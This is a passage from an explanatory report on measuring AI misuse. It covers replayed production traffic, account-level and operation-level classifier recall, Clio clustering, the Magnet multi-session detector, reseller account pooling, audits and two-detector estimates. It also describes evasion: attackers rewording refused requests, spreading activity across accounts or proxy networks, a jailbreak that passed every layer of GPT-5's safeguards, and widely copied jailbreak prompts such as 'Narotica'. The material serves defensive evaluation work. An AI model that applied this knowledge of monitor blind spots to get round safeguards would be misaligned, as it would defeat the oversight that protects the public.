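| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 55.9 → 46.6 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 10.8 → 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 59.5 → 47.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 27.1 → 20.1 |
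| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 → 5.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 19.8 → 22.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 3.6 → 2.7 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 12.6 → 10.1 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0 → 0.9 |

The ratio between the two columns varies widely by category. For GPT-5.4, the rate on the hard set is about 130 times the representative rate for violent wrongdoing and about 1,300 times for violence. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the model had no failures on the hard set, but its representative rate is still expected to be about 10 unsafe responses per 100,000. The ratio varies partly because the representative rate also depends on how often users raise each subject.

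The hard set also did not reliably predict whether the new model would be better or worse. It showed a change in eight categories, but the representative estimate moved in the same direction in only four. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. OpenAI found statistically significant improvements on the hard set for nonviolent wrongdoing and self-harm, and the representative estimates for both also improved.

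In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically at OpenAI. They replayed production conversations with a new model, as OpenAI had done for GPT-5.4, and compared the resulting predictions with what happened after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

For categories of unsafe output whose real rate changed by at least half, replayed traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The hard production set predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. These percentages are rough because the comparison covers at most nine categories for each new model. The hard set's conversations were also real, but they were not a representative sample.

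Williams and colleagues also tried to predict GPT-5.4's production rates from its hard-set scores, using a line fitted on logarithmic scales to the scores and production rates of earlier models. Replayed traffic gave better estimates in six of nine categories. It was no more accurate than simply assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, mainly because many rates barely changed. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

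Real traffic also changes over time. Rates of unsafe behaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A set of real conversations can therefore go out of date even if the model does not change, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic available.

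### What replayed traffic would miss about misuse

Replay measures the model's behaviour across all users, and malicious users are a tiny fraction of them. The study used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. It left out temporary chats, API traffic, business accounts, conversations with attached files and the coding tool Codex. Many attackers work in settings like these. In Anthropic's cyber study, for example, most of the banned accounts had misused the company's coding tool. People with something to hide may also be more likely to opt out of data sharing.

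The method also depends on a grader, and Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 grader to make their predictions and to measure the outcome. If the grader could not detect some kind of harm, both the predictions and the measurement would miss it, and the predictions would still look accurate. The grader could easily miss polite romance-scam messages, for example.

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a dangerous kind of request appears once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe harms.

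## Can a test on single conversations measure misuse spread over sessions and accounts?

A test on single conversations can measure misuse spread over sessions and accounts only if the developer also knows how the classifier's misses cluster and which conversations come from the same attacker. Most published recall figures are per prompt or per conversation, but developers suspend accounts and try to break up whole operations. The same classifier can look excellent or nearly useless depending on whether the developer counts prompts, conversations, accounts or operations.

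### From conversations to accounts

Suppose a classifier flags each malicious conversation with probability *r*, and an attacker has *k* conversations on one account. If the misses are independent, so that a miss in one conversation makes a miss in the next no more likely, then

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

With *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, a classifier misses 70% of malicious conversations but has a 97% chance of flagging such an attacker at least once.

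Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker tends to keep the same language, subject and phrasing. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Someone who asked for many such translations could therefore have got past them repeatedly. If the misses are perfectly correlated, the classifier flags either all ten of an attacker's conversations or none, and the chance stays at 30%.

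Intermediate cases are also possible. If a classifier flags 60% of the conversations from half of the attackers and none from the other half, its recall on conversations is still 30%, but it flags about 50% of the attackers. A test set of unrelated conversations can't distinguish these cases.

Checking more of an attacker's conversations hardly helps a classifier catch them when those conversations look ordinary. If the classifier flags 0.2% of an attacker's conversations and 0.1% of a benign user's, then after ten conversations each, it will have flagged about 2% of such attackers and 1% of benign users at least once.

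Counting flags over a much longer period could separate the two groups. After 10,000 conversations, the attacker would have about 20 flags and the benign user about 10, so a threshold of 15 flags would catch roughly 90% of these attackers and wrongly catch 8% of equally active benign users. But flag rates vary among benign users. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so an honest security professional could collect flags faster than this attacker.

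False alarms also accumulate. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of the accounts are malicious. The classifier catches 30% of malicious conversations and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the table, all errors are assumed to be independent.

| Rule for flagging an account | Malicious accounts flagged | Benign accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
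| At least one flagged conversation | 9.7 of 10 | about 995 | 1% |
| At least two flagged conversations | 8.5 of 10 | about 4.5 | 66% |

The second rule's large apparent advantage depends on false alarms falling on different accounts each time. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Job seekers and players of that game are likely to return with similar conversations. If all the false alarms fell on the same 0.1% of benign accounts, about 100 of those accounts would reach the two-flag threshold, and precision would be about 8%.

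### One attacker with several accounts

Now suppose the attacker in the first example spreads the ten conversations over five accounts, with two on each. The misses are again independent.

| What the developer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of malicious conversations flagged | 30% |
| Chance of flagging any given account | 51% |
| Chance of flagging at least one of the five accounts | 97% |
| Chance of flagging all five accounts | 3.5% |

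Investigators have a 97% chance of getting a lead, but the developer has a 3.5% chance of removing the whole operation if it bans only the accounts it flags. On average, between two and three of the five accounts would remain active.

Tracing links between accounts can help more than improving the classifier. If finding one account gives investigators an 80% chance of tracing each of the others, the chance of removing all five accounts rises from 3.5% to 59%. Without links, raising the classifier's recall from 30% to 50% would increase that chance only to 24%.

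A developer that bans accounts should report the share of malicious accounts it flags and the false positive rate for similarly active benign accounts. It should measure both on whole account histories, because calculating them from *r* would require assuming how the errors are correlated. For operations that use several accounts, it should report how often it finds at least one of the accounts and what share of them it removes.

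The chance of catching at least one account in an operation is misleading by itself because it rises with the number of accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously. A developer with a 0.1% chance of catching each of 20,000 accounts would almost certainly catch at least one, but would leave about 19,980 in place. Anthropic also said that new accounts replaced the banned ones, so even the share of accounts removed on a given day can overstate the disruption.

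Recall on single conversations is still the relevant figure for a classifier that blocks answers, since each miss may give the attacker something useful. The delay before the first flag also matters. At 30% recall, an attacker has a 34% chance of completing three conversations without being flagged. That delay may be acceptable when a project takes months, but the extortion group in Anthropic's records went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

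### Account-level enforcement

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes enforcement against accounts as well as individual answers. Automated systems scan conversations, and biological-threat experts help review them. OpenAI bans users who try to create a biological threat, takes measures against people who return through other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request to tell their end users apart, so that OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off the whole app. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends the identifier and may revoke a company's access if the company refuses to use it.

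The accuracy figures in the same card are for content classifiers. The first-stage topic classifier had 96.0% recall. The second-stage monitor had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Neither result measures the share of malicious users that OpenAI bans, the share of bans that are mistaken, or the share of returning users it recognises.

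Red-teaming provides some indirect evidence that persistent attackers would stand out in an account-level review. On a platform run by the testing company Gray Swan, OpenAI's safeguards blocked people attempting biological-weapons jailbreaks once every four messages on average. But the average could hide the attackers who matter most, a few skilled people whom the safeguards rarely blocked.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of the GPT-5 safeguards. OpenAI argued that in practice its creator would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. This is plausible for someone who develops a jailbreak by trial and error on one account, but less so for someone who gets the finished jailbreak from another person and so triggers none of those earlier flags. OpenAI was also predicting enforcement rather than reporting a measured ban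 rate.

In the later GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk at the level of operations and campaigns, because users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. It has also given its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high-risk. But it tests the misuse monitor on the same kinds of examples it used for GPT-5.6, and gives no error rate for the account-level process it describes.

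### Summaries of a user's activity

A reviewer judging a whole account may face hundreds of long conversations. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic condensed this material when it first let Claude operate a computer. In their example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single interaction may look the same in both cases.

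The system first uses a language model to condense each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions for a human reviewer to check. The model also has instructions to report overtly harmful use that is not on the list of expected harms, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

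Human raters judged 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm, and 98% complete enough. These ratings show that the first stage keeps most of the relevant information, but they don't test whether the second stage recognises a click farm. Sumers and colleagues measured precision and recall for the reports on overall use, but did not publish the results.

Their review process would also have made recall hard to estimate. Reviewers read the report first and checked the underlying conversations only if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. If a report wrongly described a malicious user as harmless, nobody would normally have read the conversations. The team could have looked for such misses by fully reviewing a random sample of accounts reported as harmless, or by adding accounts it already knew to be malicious.

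OpenAI also uses "safety summaries" of earlier context, which it says help ChatGPT recognise harmful intent within and across conversations. OpenAI developed them with mental health experts for sensitive situations, so they are not a general detector of fraud or hacking.

### An experiment on reading sessions together

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared detectors that read a user's sessions separately with detectors that combine them. All three used the same Gemini model on the same 336 scenarios.

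- The per-session detector judged each session by itself.
- The compression detector selected the 20 messages across all sessions that were most similar to descriptions of known attacks, and judged them together.
- Magnet kept a checklist for each user. Experts had listed the components that each type of attack requires, and the model marked which ones the assistant had supplied in each session.

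If *v*ⱼ is the list of yes-or-no marks for session *j*, the user's checklist after *n* sessions is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

Magnet keeps a component marked once any session has supplied it, and doesn't count repeats. It flags the user when the marked components make up a preset fraction of those for any one attack.

The counts in the table are calculated as if half of the scenarios were attacks, which fits the published rates. Magnet's precision is derived from its recall and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

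| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 126 | 6 |

Combining sessions raised recall by about 30 percentage points, and either method of combining them produced most of that gain. The two combined detectors differed by only five attacks, too few to show that the checklist is better. Adding harmless sessions to the attacks had little effect on any of the detectors.

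The precision figures would not hold on a real service, where attackers are rare. Six false alarms in 168 is a false positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the earlier example with 99,990 benign accounts and ten attackers would produce about 3,600 false alarms.

The benign half of the test is also unusual because it mixed ordinary WildChat conversations with unsuccessful attack attempts. A developer would usually want to know about someone who tried and failed to build a phishing kit, but in this test flagging such a user apparently counted as an error. The labels therefore measure whether a user obtained harmful capabilities rather than whether the user was malicious.

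All the attacks came from language models and covered only phishing and an incendiary device. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that a checklist cannot detect an attack that no expert has broken down in advance. They also assume that each attacker uses only one user ID. Long histories would probably cause another problem. Because marks on the checklist never expire, a web developer who builds login pages one year and writes automated emails the next could gradually complete part of a phishing checklist.

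### Clusters across accounts

A summary of one user's activity cannot show that hundreds of other users are doing the same thing. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues used to find the classifier errors described earlier, compares conversations across accounts. A language model describes each conversation's topic, and the system converts the descriptions into numerical vectors and groups similar ones. A model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

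In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic into a large cluster. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. A perfect classifier of single conversations could have caught the second group but not the first, because the violation in the keyword case was the coordination.

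Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned them to the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio sorts conversations by topic. The test contained no hidden networks of accounts, so the 94% does not measure how much coordinated abuse Clio would find.

They also compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a concern score that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave to each conversation. Across clusters, the average score and the share of flagged conversations correlated at 0.71, so one accounts for about half the variation in the other. This comparison can help identify kinds of conversation that the classifiers handle badly, but it cannot measure their recall on accounts because it averages over clusters and treats another model's judgement as correct.

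Clio is of little use for a single case of extreme misuse, which forms no cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it cannot prove a pattern is absent. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, since it could include innocent users. Staff review the conversations first. The success of the process therefore depends on the clustering, on which clusters someone opens, and on the investigation that follows.

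### When an account is not one person

All these methods become harder to interpret when several people share an account or one service spreads its customers over many accounts, and resellers do both. Clio led Anthropic to several accounts that were selling unauthorised access to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that distribute traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, both on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic may not know which accounts on different platforms belong to the same network.

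Software for sharing access is easy to find. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into an interface other programs can use. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to 64 AI services, and 304 of the routes (19.1%) included a way to select or rotate accounts. One project they studied closely can use a pool of accounts to serve requests through a single interface. Another uses ChatGPT's anonymous free access, so its requests are not tied to a registered account.

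The 19.1% is a share of software routes, not of users or traffic. Half of the projects had at most one star on GitHub, while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. The study also leaves out routes that rely solely on paid subscriptions or developer interfaces. Hou and colleagues do not attribute malicious intent to the software's developers, and many of its users may only want free answers. But the study shows that an AI company cannot assume that an account's history belongs to one person. The researchers recommend that AI companies monitor coordinated use of free allowances across accounts.

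Pooling customers across accounts removes most of the benefit of having several chances to flag the same account. If a reseller spreads a malicious customer's ten conversations over ten accounts, a classifier with 30% recall has only a 30% chance of flagging that customer's activity on each account. The customer's conversations alone would almost never trigger a rule that requires two flags on the same account.

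Pooling also makes a test harder to score correctly. Suppose each of the ten accounts carries another 1,000 conversations from harmless customers. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, each account has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm among those conversations. If the test labels the whole account malicious, that false alarm counts as a successful detection. A checklist like Magnet's could make a similar mistake by combining components that unrelated customers had requested into an attack that none of them was planning.

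OpenAI's safety identifier would solve part of this problem for companies that report their users accurately, but a reseller that wants to conceal its customers has a strong reason not to. Developers can also look for links between accounts through payment details, devices and network addresses, which Isak and Dressman suggest as subjects for future work. These links can be wrong, because colleagues or members of a household may share any of the three. A developer should therefore measure how often its links join unrelated accounts and how often they miss connected ones.

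### A test set of accounts and operations

In July 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues noted that nobody had publicly evaluated the main AI companies' in-house monitoring. Their benchmark consists of single prompts, so it could not have measured account-level detection even with access to those systems.

A suitable test set would contain complete account histories in their original order, including the ordinary conversations between the malicious ones. Its benign accounts should be as active as the malicious ones and should include people in fields such as security and biology, whose work often causes false alarms. If several people use an account, each of its conversations would need a label identifying the user. Each account would also need a label identifying any operation it belongs to.

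The developer should also put all the accounts from one operation in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise a classifier could learn an operation's standing prompt from a training account and recognise it in a test account, and the test would overstate how well the classifier finds new operations.

Operations that investigators have already uncovered can supply realistic histories, but they don't show how many connected accounts the investigators missed. If a developer stages an operation by giving red-teamers ordinary accounts and a project lasting several weeks, it knows every account they use and can count the ones its reviewers fail to link. The red-teamers may still behave differently from real attackers, so a threshold chosen on staged accounts could fail on real ones. The threshold of Mishra and colleagues' conversation detector similarly failed when they moved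 from synthetic to human-written attacks.

A test has far fewer independent cases than conversations when many of the conversations come from the same operation. Suppose it contains 1,000 malicious conversations from 20 operations, and the developer detects 17 of the operations. Recall on operations is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. If the developer had instead flagged 850 of the conversations and treated all 1,000 as independent, it would have reported the same 85% recall with an interval of only about 83% to 87%.

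## How far can observed traffic serve as ground truth?

Observed malicious traffic can show that a classifier missed particular cases, but it cannot by itself show what share of all malicious use the classifier catches. A developer learns about a malicious account when a classifier flags it, an investigator follows a lead to it, or someone outside the company reports it. An account that escapes all three is never recorded as malicious. Random audits and comparisons between detectors can estimate how many such accounts there are, but both work much better for common kinds of misuse than for rare ones.

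### How cases enter the record

If a test set contains only cases that the classifier itself found, its recall on that set is 100%, however many attackers it misses in use. Adding cases from other sources reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a service has 100 malicious accounts. Its classifier flags 60 of them, and investigators and outside tips uncover 40, including 24 that the classifier also flagged. The developer knows of 76 malicious accounts, so measured recall is 60 out of 76, or 79%. True recall is 60%, because another 24 malicious accounts were never found.

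Such a test set also disadvantages a new classifier that works differently from the old one. If the new classifier caught 20 of the 24 unknown accounts, those 20 would look like false alarms until someone reviewed them.

A test set built from cases that a classifier missed has the opposite bias. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built one mostly from toxic chatbot messages that a version of OpenAI's moderation tool had failed to flag. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the tool's next version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI's tool because the test left out the toxic messages that the earlier version had caught.

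Published cases are a further selection from observed traffic. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse", so a test built from them would contain too many unusual operations and too few routine ones.

The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's cyber study are a broader sample, but Guru and colleagues chose them "because we had enough detail" to map what each user had done. An account that Anthropic bans after one message leaves little to map, so the sample probably includes too many users who did a great deal before Anthropic stopped them. Their median of 16 attack techniques may therefore be higher than the median for all banned accounts.

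Detection also affects later samples. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour that the study revealed. Next year's banned accounts may therefore show more of that behaviour even if attackers don't change. The 832 accounts are also no longer a fair test of the updated classifiers, because Anthropic based the updates on what it learned from them.

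### Attackers respond to safeguards

What attackers type depends on the safeguards they face. Some users in Anthropic's records reworded refused requests, and the influenza researcher kept to older, less protected models. A log of past traffic therefore records how people behaved under the old classifier. If a new one blocks more of the plainly worded requests, some users will reword them or move to another service, and recall measured on the old log won't reflect that.

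This makes an absence of cases hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. Attackers may have given up on those models or used them without Anthropic noticing. They were still interested in advanced models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways, all unsuccessful, to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

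### When the log does not reveal intent

Even a complete log would not show which users were malicious, because some requests are dual-use. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, some of his work on those companies' systems was the kind of security research they pay for.

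Another group in Anthropic's records, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and tested the results in its own laboratory, as security researchers do. The group also targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies, and stole personal data. A reviewer who saw only the laboratory sessions would have had little reason to call them malicious.

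Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations, cannot definitively determine what a user intends. For higher-risk cyber work, Anthropic now asks professionals to join a verification programme, so it doesn't have to rely on the text alone. The programme could also supply reliable benign examples of dual-use requests, though only from people willing to identify themselves.

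Wrong labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose reviewers label 100 conversations malicious, but 20 of them came from honest professionals. If the classifier flags 60 of the 80 malicious conversations and correctly passes the 20 honest ones, its recall is 75%, but the developer will measure 60%.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of traffic, so detectors don't influence which conversations are reviewed. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a million reviewed conversations would include about 100 malicious ones. At one minute per conversation, the review would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. If the classifier had flagged 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still be about 50% to 70%.

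Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, worked out how social media platforms could reduce this effort. Flagged items are few enough to check directly, so most of the effort goes into estimating how many violations remain among the unflagged ones. As a test, they built a simple keyword filter for toxic comments on news sites. Its accuracy (the share of all comments it classified correctly) was about 95%, but its recall was only 33%. The accuracy was high because most comments were harmless and the filter left most of those unflagged.

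Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter let through. To estimate a share *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

*n* ≈ 96 (1 − *p*) / *p*

labels. That is about 2,200 for the toxic comments, but 960,000 if *p* is 1 in 10,000.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. A separate classifier sorts the unflagged items into bins by risk score, reviewers label a random sample from each bin, and the developer scales each sample's result up to the full size of its bin. Inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because people supply the labels and sample every bin. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling.

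When misuse is rare, a sample of the low-scoring bin may still not show how many malicious conversations the score missed. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a risk score places 900 of those among the 100,000 most suspicious. Reviewing 10,000 conversations from that group would uncover about 90 malicious ones. The other 9.9 million conversations contain the remaining 100, and a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them about 90% of the time. Finding none in 10,000 is consistent with as many as 3,000 malicious conversations in that bin. After 20,000 reviews, the developer could not tell whether the score had placed nearly all of the malicious conversations in the high-scoring group or less than a quarter of them.

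Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs audits of this kind every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples popular and risky posts more heavily, then corrects for this when estimating prevalence. Every post has some chance of selection, even if it has no risk score. A language model labels the posts for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with prevalence, so they were a poor guide to how common violations were.

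Cheap labelling has its own difficulty when violations are rare. If the labeller has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, and the true prevalence is *π*, then

measured prevalence = *rπ* + *f* (1 − *π*)

Dobi and colleagues calculate that when prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and the same false positive rate, a million conversations would produce about 1,000 false cases and at most 100 real ones. If all of these were counted as misuse, a classifier that flagged 60 of the real cases and almost none of the false ones would appear to have a recall of about 5%.

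The developer could solve the equation for *π* to correct the estimate, but would need to know *f* very precisely. In this example, taking *f* to be 0.11% when it is really 0.10% would reduce the estimated prevalence to zero. Having people check all 1,100 apparent cases would be safer, and is feasible. That would remove the false ones, but would not recover any malicious conversations the labeller had missed.

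The misuse classifier may share some of those misses. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, warn that an audit can hide errors if it relies on the same policy, training and tools as the system it checks. As with the shared grader in OpenAI's replay study, the audit and the classifier could miss the same cases, and the audit would then overstate the classifier's recall.

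Tamkin and colleagues ran a limited audit of this kind, comparing Anthropic's classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's concern scores on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each group may not have broken the rules.

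An audit can also cover only traffic that the developer keeps and may read. Anthropic's safety analyses with Clio excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice and counting how many animals turn up both times. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and note that it works for any search by two or more people or agents. If one detector finds *n*₁ cases, another finds *n*₂, and *n*₁₂ are on both lists, then

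estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

In the example of the 100 malicious accounts, the classifier found 60. Investigators and tips found 40, and the classifier had also caught 24 of those, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all malicious accounts, the total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two methods together found 76 different accounts, so on that assumption they both missed the other 24.

The calculation needs no audit, but it assumes every case is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. The estimate is also imprecise when the lists are short, and with these numbers chance alone could easily move it by 10 or 20 accounts. Webster and Kemp found substantial errors in some published applications of the standard formulas.

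A more serious error arises when both detectors tend to find the same cases. Suppose 50 of the attackers are careless and 50 are careful. The classifier catches 90% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones, while investigators and tips find 70% and 10%. The lists still contain 60 and 40 accounts, but about 33 accounts are now on both.

| | Detectors find cases independently | Both find careless attackers more easily |
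|---|---|---|
| Accounts on both lists | 24 | 33 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 73 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 24 | 6 |
| Actual number missed by both | 24 | 33 |
| Classifier's recall on accounts from investigators and tips | 60% | 83% |
| Classifier's recall on all known accounts | 79% | 90% |
| Classifier's true recall | 60% | 60% |

The developer would see only the two lists, so could not tell which column applied. The second column is more realistic, because an attacker who describes his work openly is easier for both the classifier and the investigators to catch. The lists depend on each other even more if investigators get their leads from the classifier's flags. The estimated total can also be far too high, because the lists will hardly overlap if investigators look only at accounts that the classifier passed.

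Real data illustrate both problems. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) applied two toxicity detectors to a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12% of users' messages, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. The formula estimates that 13.2% of users' messages were toxic, which implies that OpenAI's tool caught 46% of them.

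That estimate is probably too high. Lin and colleagues measured only 11.7% recall for OpenAI's tool on human-labelled messages to another chatbot. Differences in the messages and toxicity standards could explain some of the gap, but the two detectors may also miss the same kinds of message. False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimated total, because a message that one tool wrongly flags usually isn't flagged by the other. But Zhao and colleagues checked messages flagged by only one tool and found that most were toxic.

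Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, reject the two-detector estimate for content moderation. An obviously wrong decision is more likely both to fail an audit and to draw an appeal, and they consider the resulting estimate too unstable to use. They propose a limit instead. If a classifier has correctly flagged *T* cases and the developer has confirmed *C* misses by any other route, then

recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*)

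Confirmed misses set an upper limit on recall no matter how they were found, because undiscovered misses can only lower it further. For example, if a platform has a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, its recall cannot exceed 87.7%, so it has failed to meet a target of 95%.

The limit equals the classifier's recall on all known cases. The 79% and 90% in the table are therefore valid upper limits on recall, but not valid estimates of it. If some of the confirmed misses might not be genuine, the developer can reduce *C* by the largest share it thinks could be mistaken. The limit can show that a classifier's recall is low but not that it is high, because a developer that doesn't look for misses will always get a limit of 100%. Agarwal and colleagues' work is theoretical, and they did not apply it to any platform's records.

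### Public collections of real conversations

Researchers outside AI companies mostly rely on two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Each contains about a million conversations with real users, but neither identifies users whom a developer has confirmed as malicious.

Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could try 25 models and compare their answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, 62% of those for sexual content. The true share of harmful conversations is probably higher, because the researchers found many that the tool had missed. Scripts may have submitted some of the other conversations in bulk. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to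 come early. Many of the users were apparently testing the models rather than trying to get something done.

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their conversations. At least one of two detectors flagged 10.46% of users' messages. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's detector flagged.

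According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the free access and lack of a login may have attracted people who wanted to push the model's limits, as well as people with low incomes or in countries without ChatGPT. But someone running a fraud has an obvious reason to avoid a service that will publish the transcript.

WildChat contains many real jailbreaks, and most of the common ones are copies. The seven most prominent prompts appear 9,845 times, and many users pasted them word for word from the internet. One of them, "Narotica", was used 3,903 times by only 211 users. A test based on known jailbreaks would therefore resemble the behaviour of WildChat's jailbreak users quite well. However, several of the prompts are for erotic writing, and few of the people who used them were likely planning a crime.

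A newer version of WildChat runs to July 2025 but has huge spikes in traffic towards the end. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024, to exclude most of the activity that doesn't look like conversation. WildChat identifies users only by hashed IP addresses, and several people can share an address or one person's address can change, so the dataset is poorly suited to testing whether a classifier catches an account over time.

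Kaur (July 2026) compared standard attack prompts with real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. By a measure of shared words, prompts within the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave almost the same result (0.19 and 0.055). Other measures, which compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts, showed that the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

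Kaur cautions that the data are a sample of ordinary use, not of attacks, so the gap shows only that a benchmark result cannot be taken as a measure of performance on general traffic.

A larger study avoided this mismatch by looking for attacks within the conversations. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat with four other collections, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability, and found negligible differences on almost all of them. From this they inferred that there is a practical limit to how complex real jailbreaks get.

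The study's definition of a jailbreak weakens that conclusion. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic toxicity score exceeded 0.5 for both the user and the model, and as an unsuccessful one if it did so only for the user. They deliberately ignored intent because it is hard to measure. An explicit story could therefore count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for a phishing email would count as normal. The study is informative about toxic chats but has little bearing on how skilled malicious users are.

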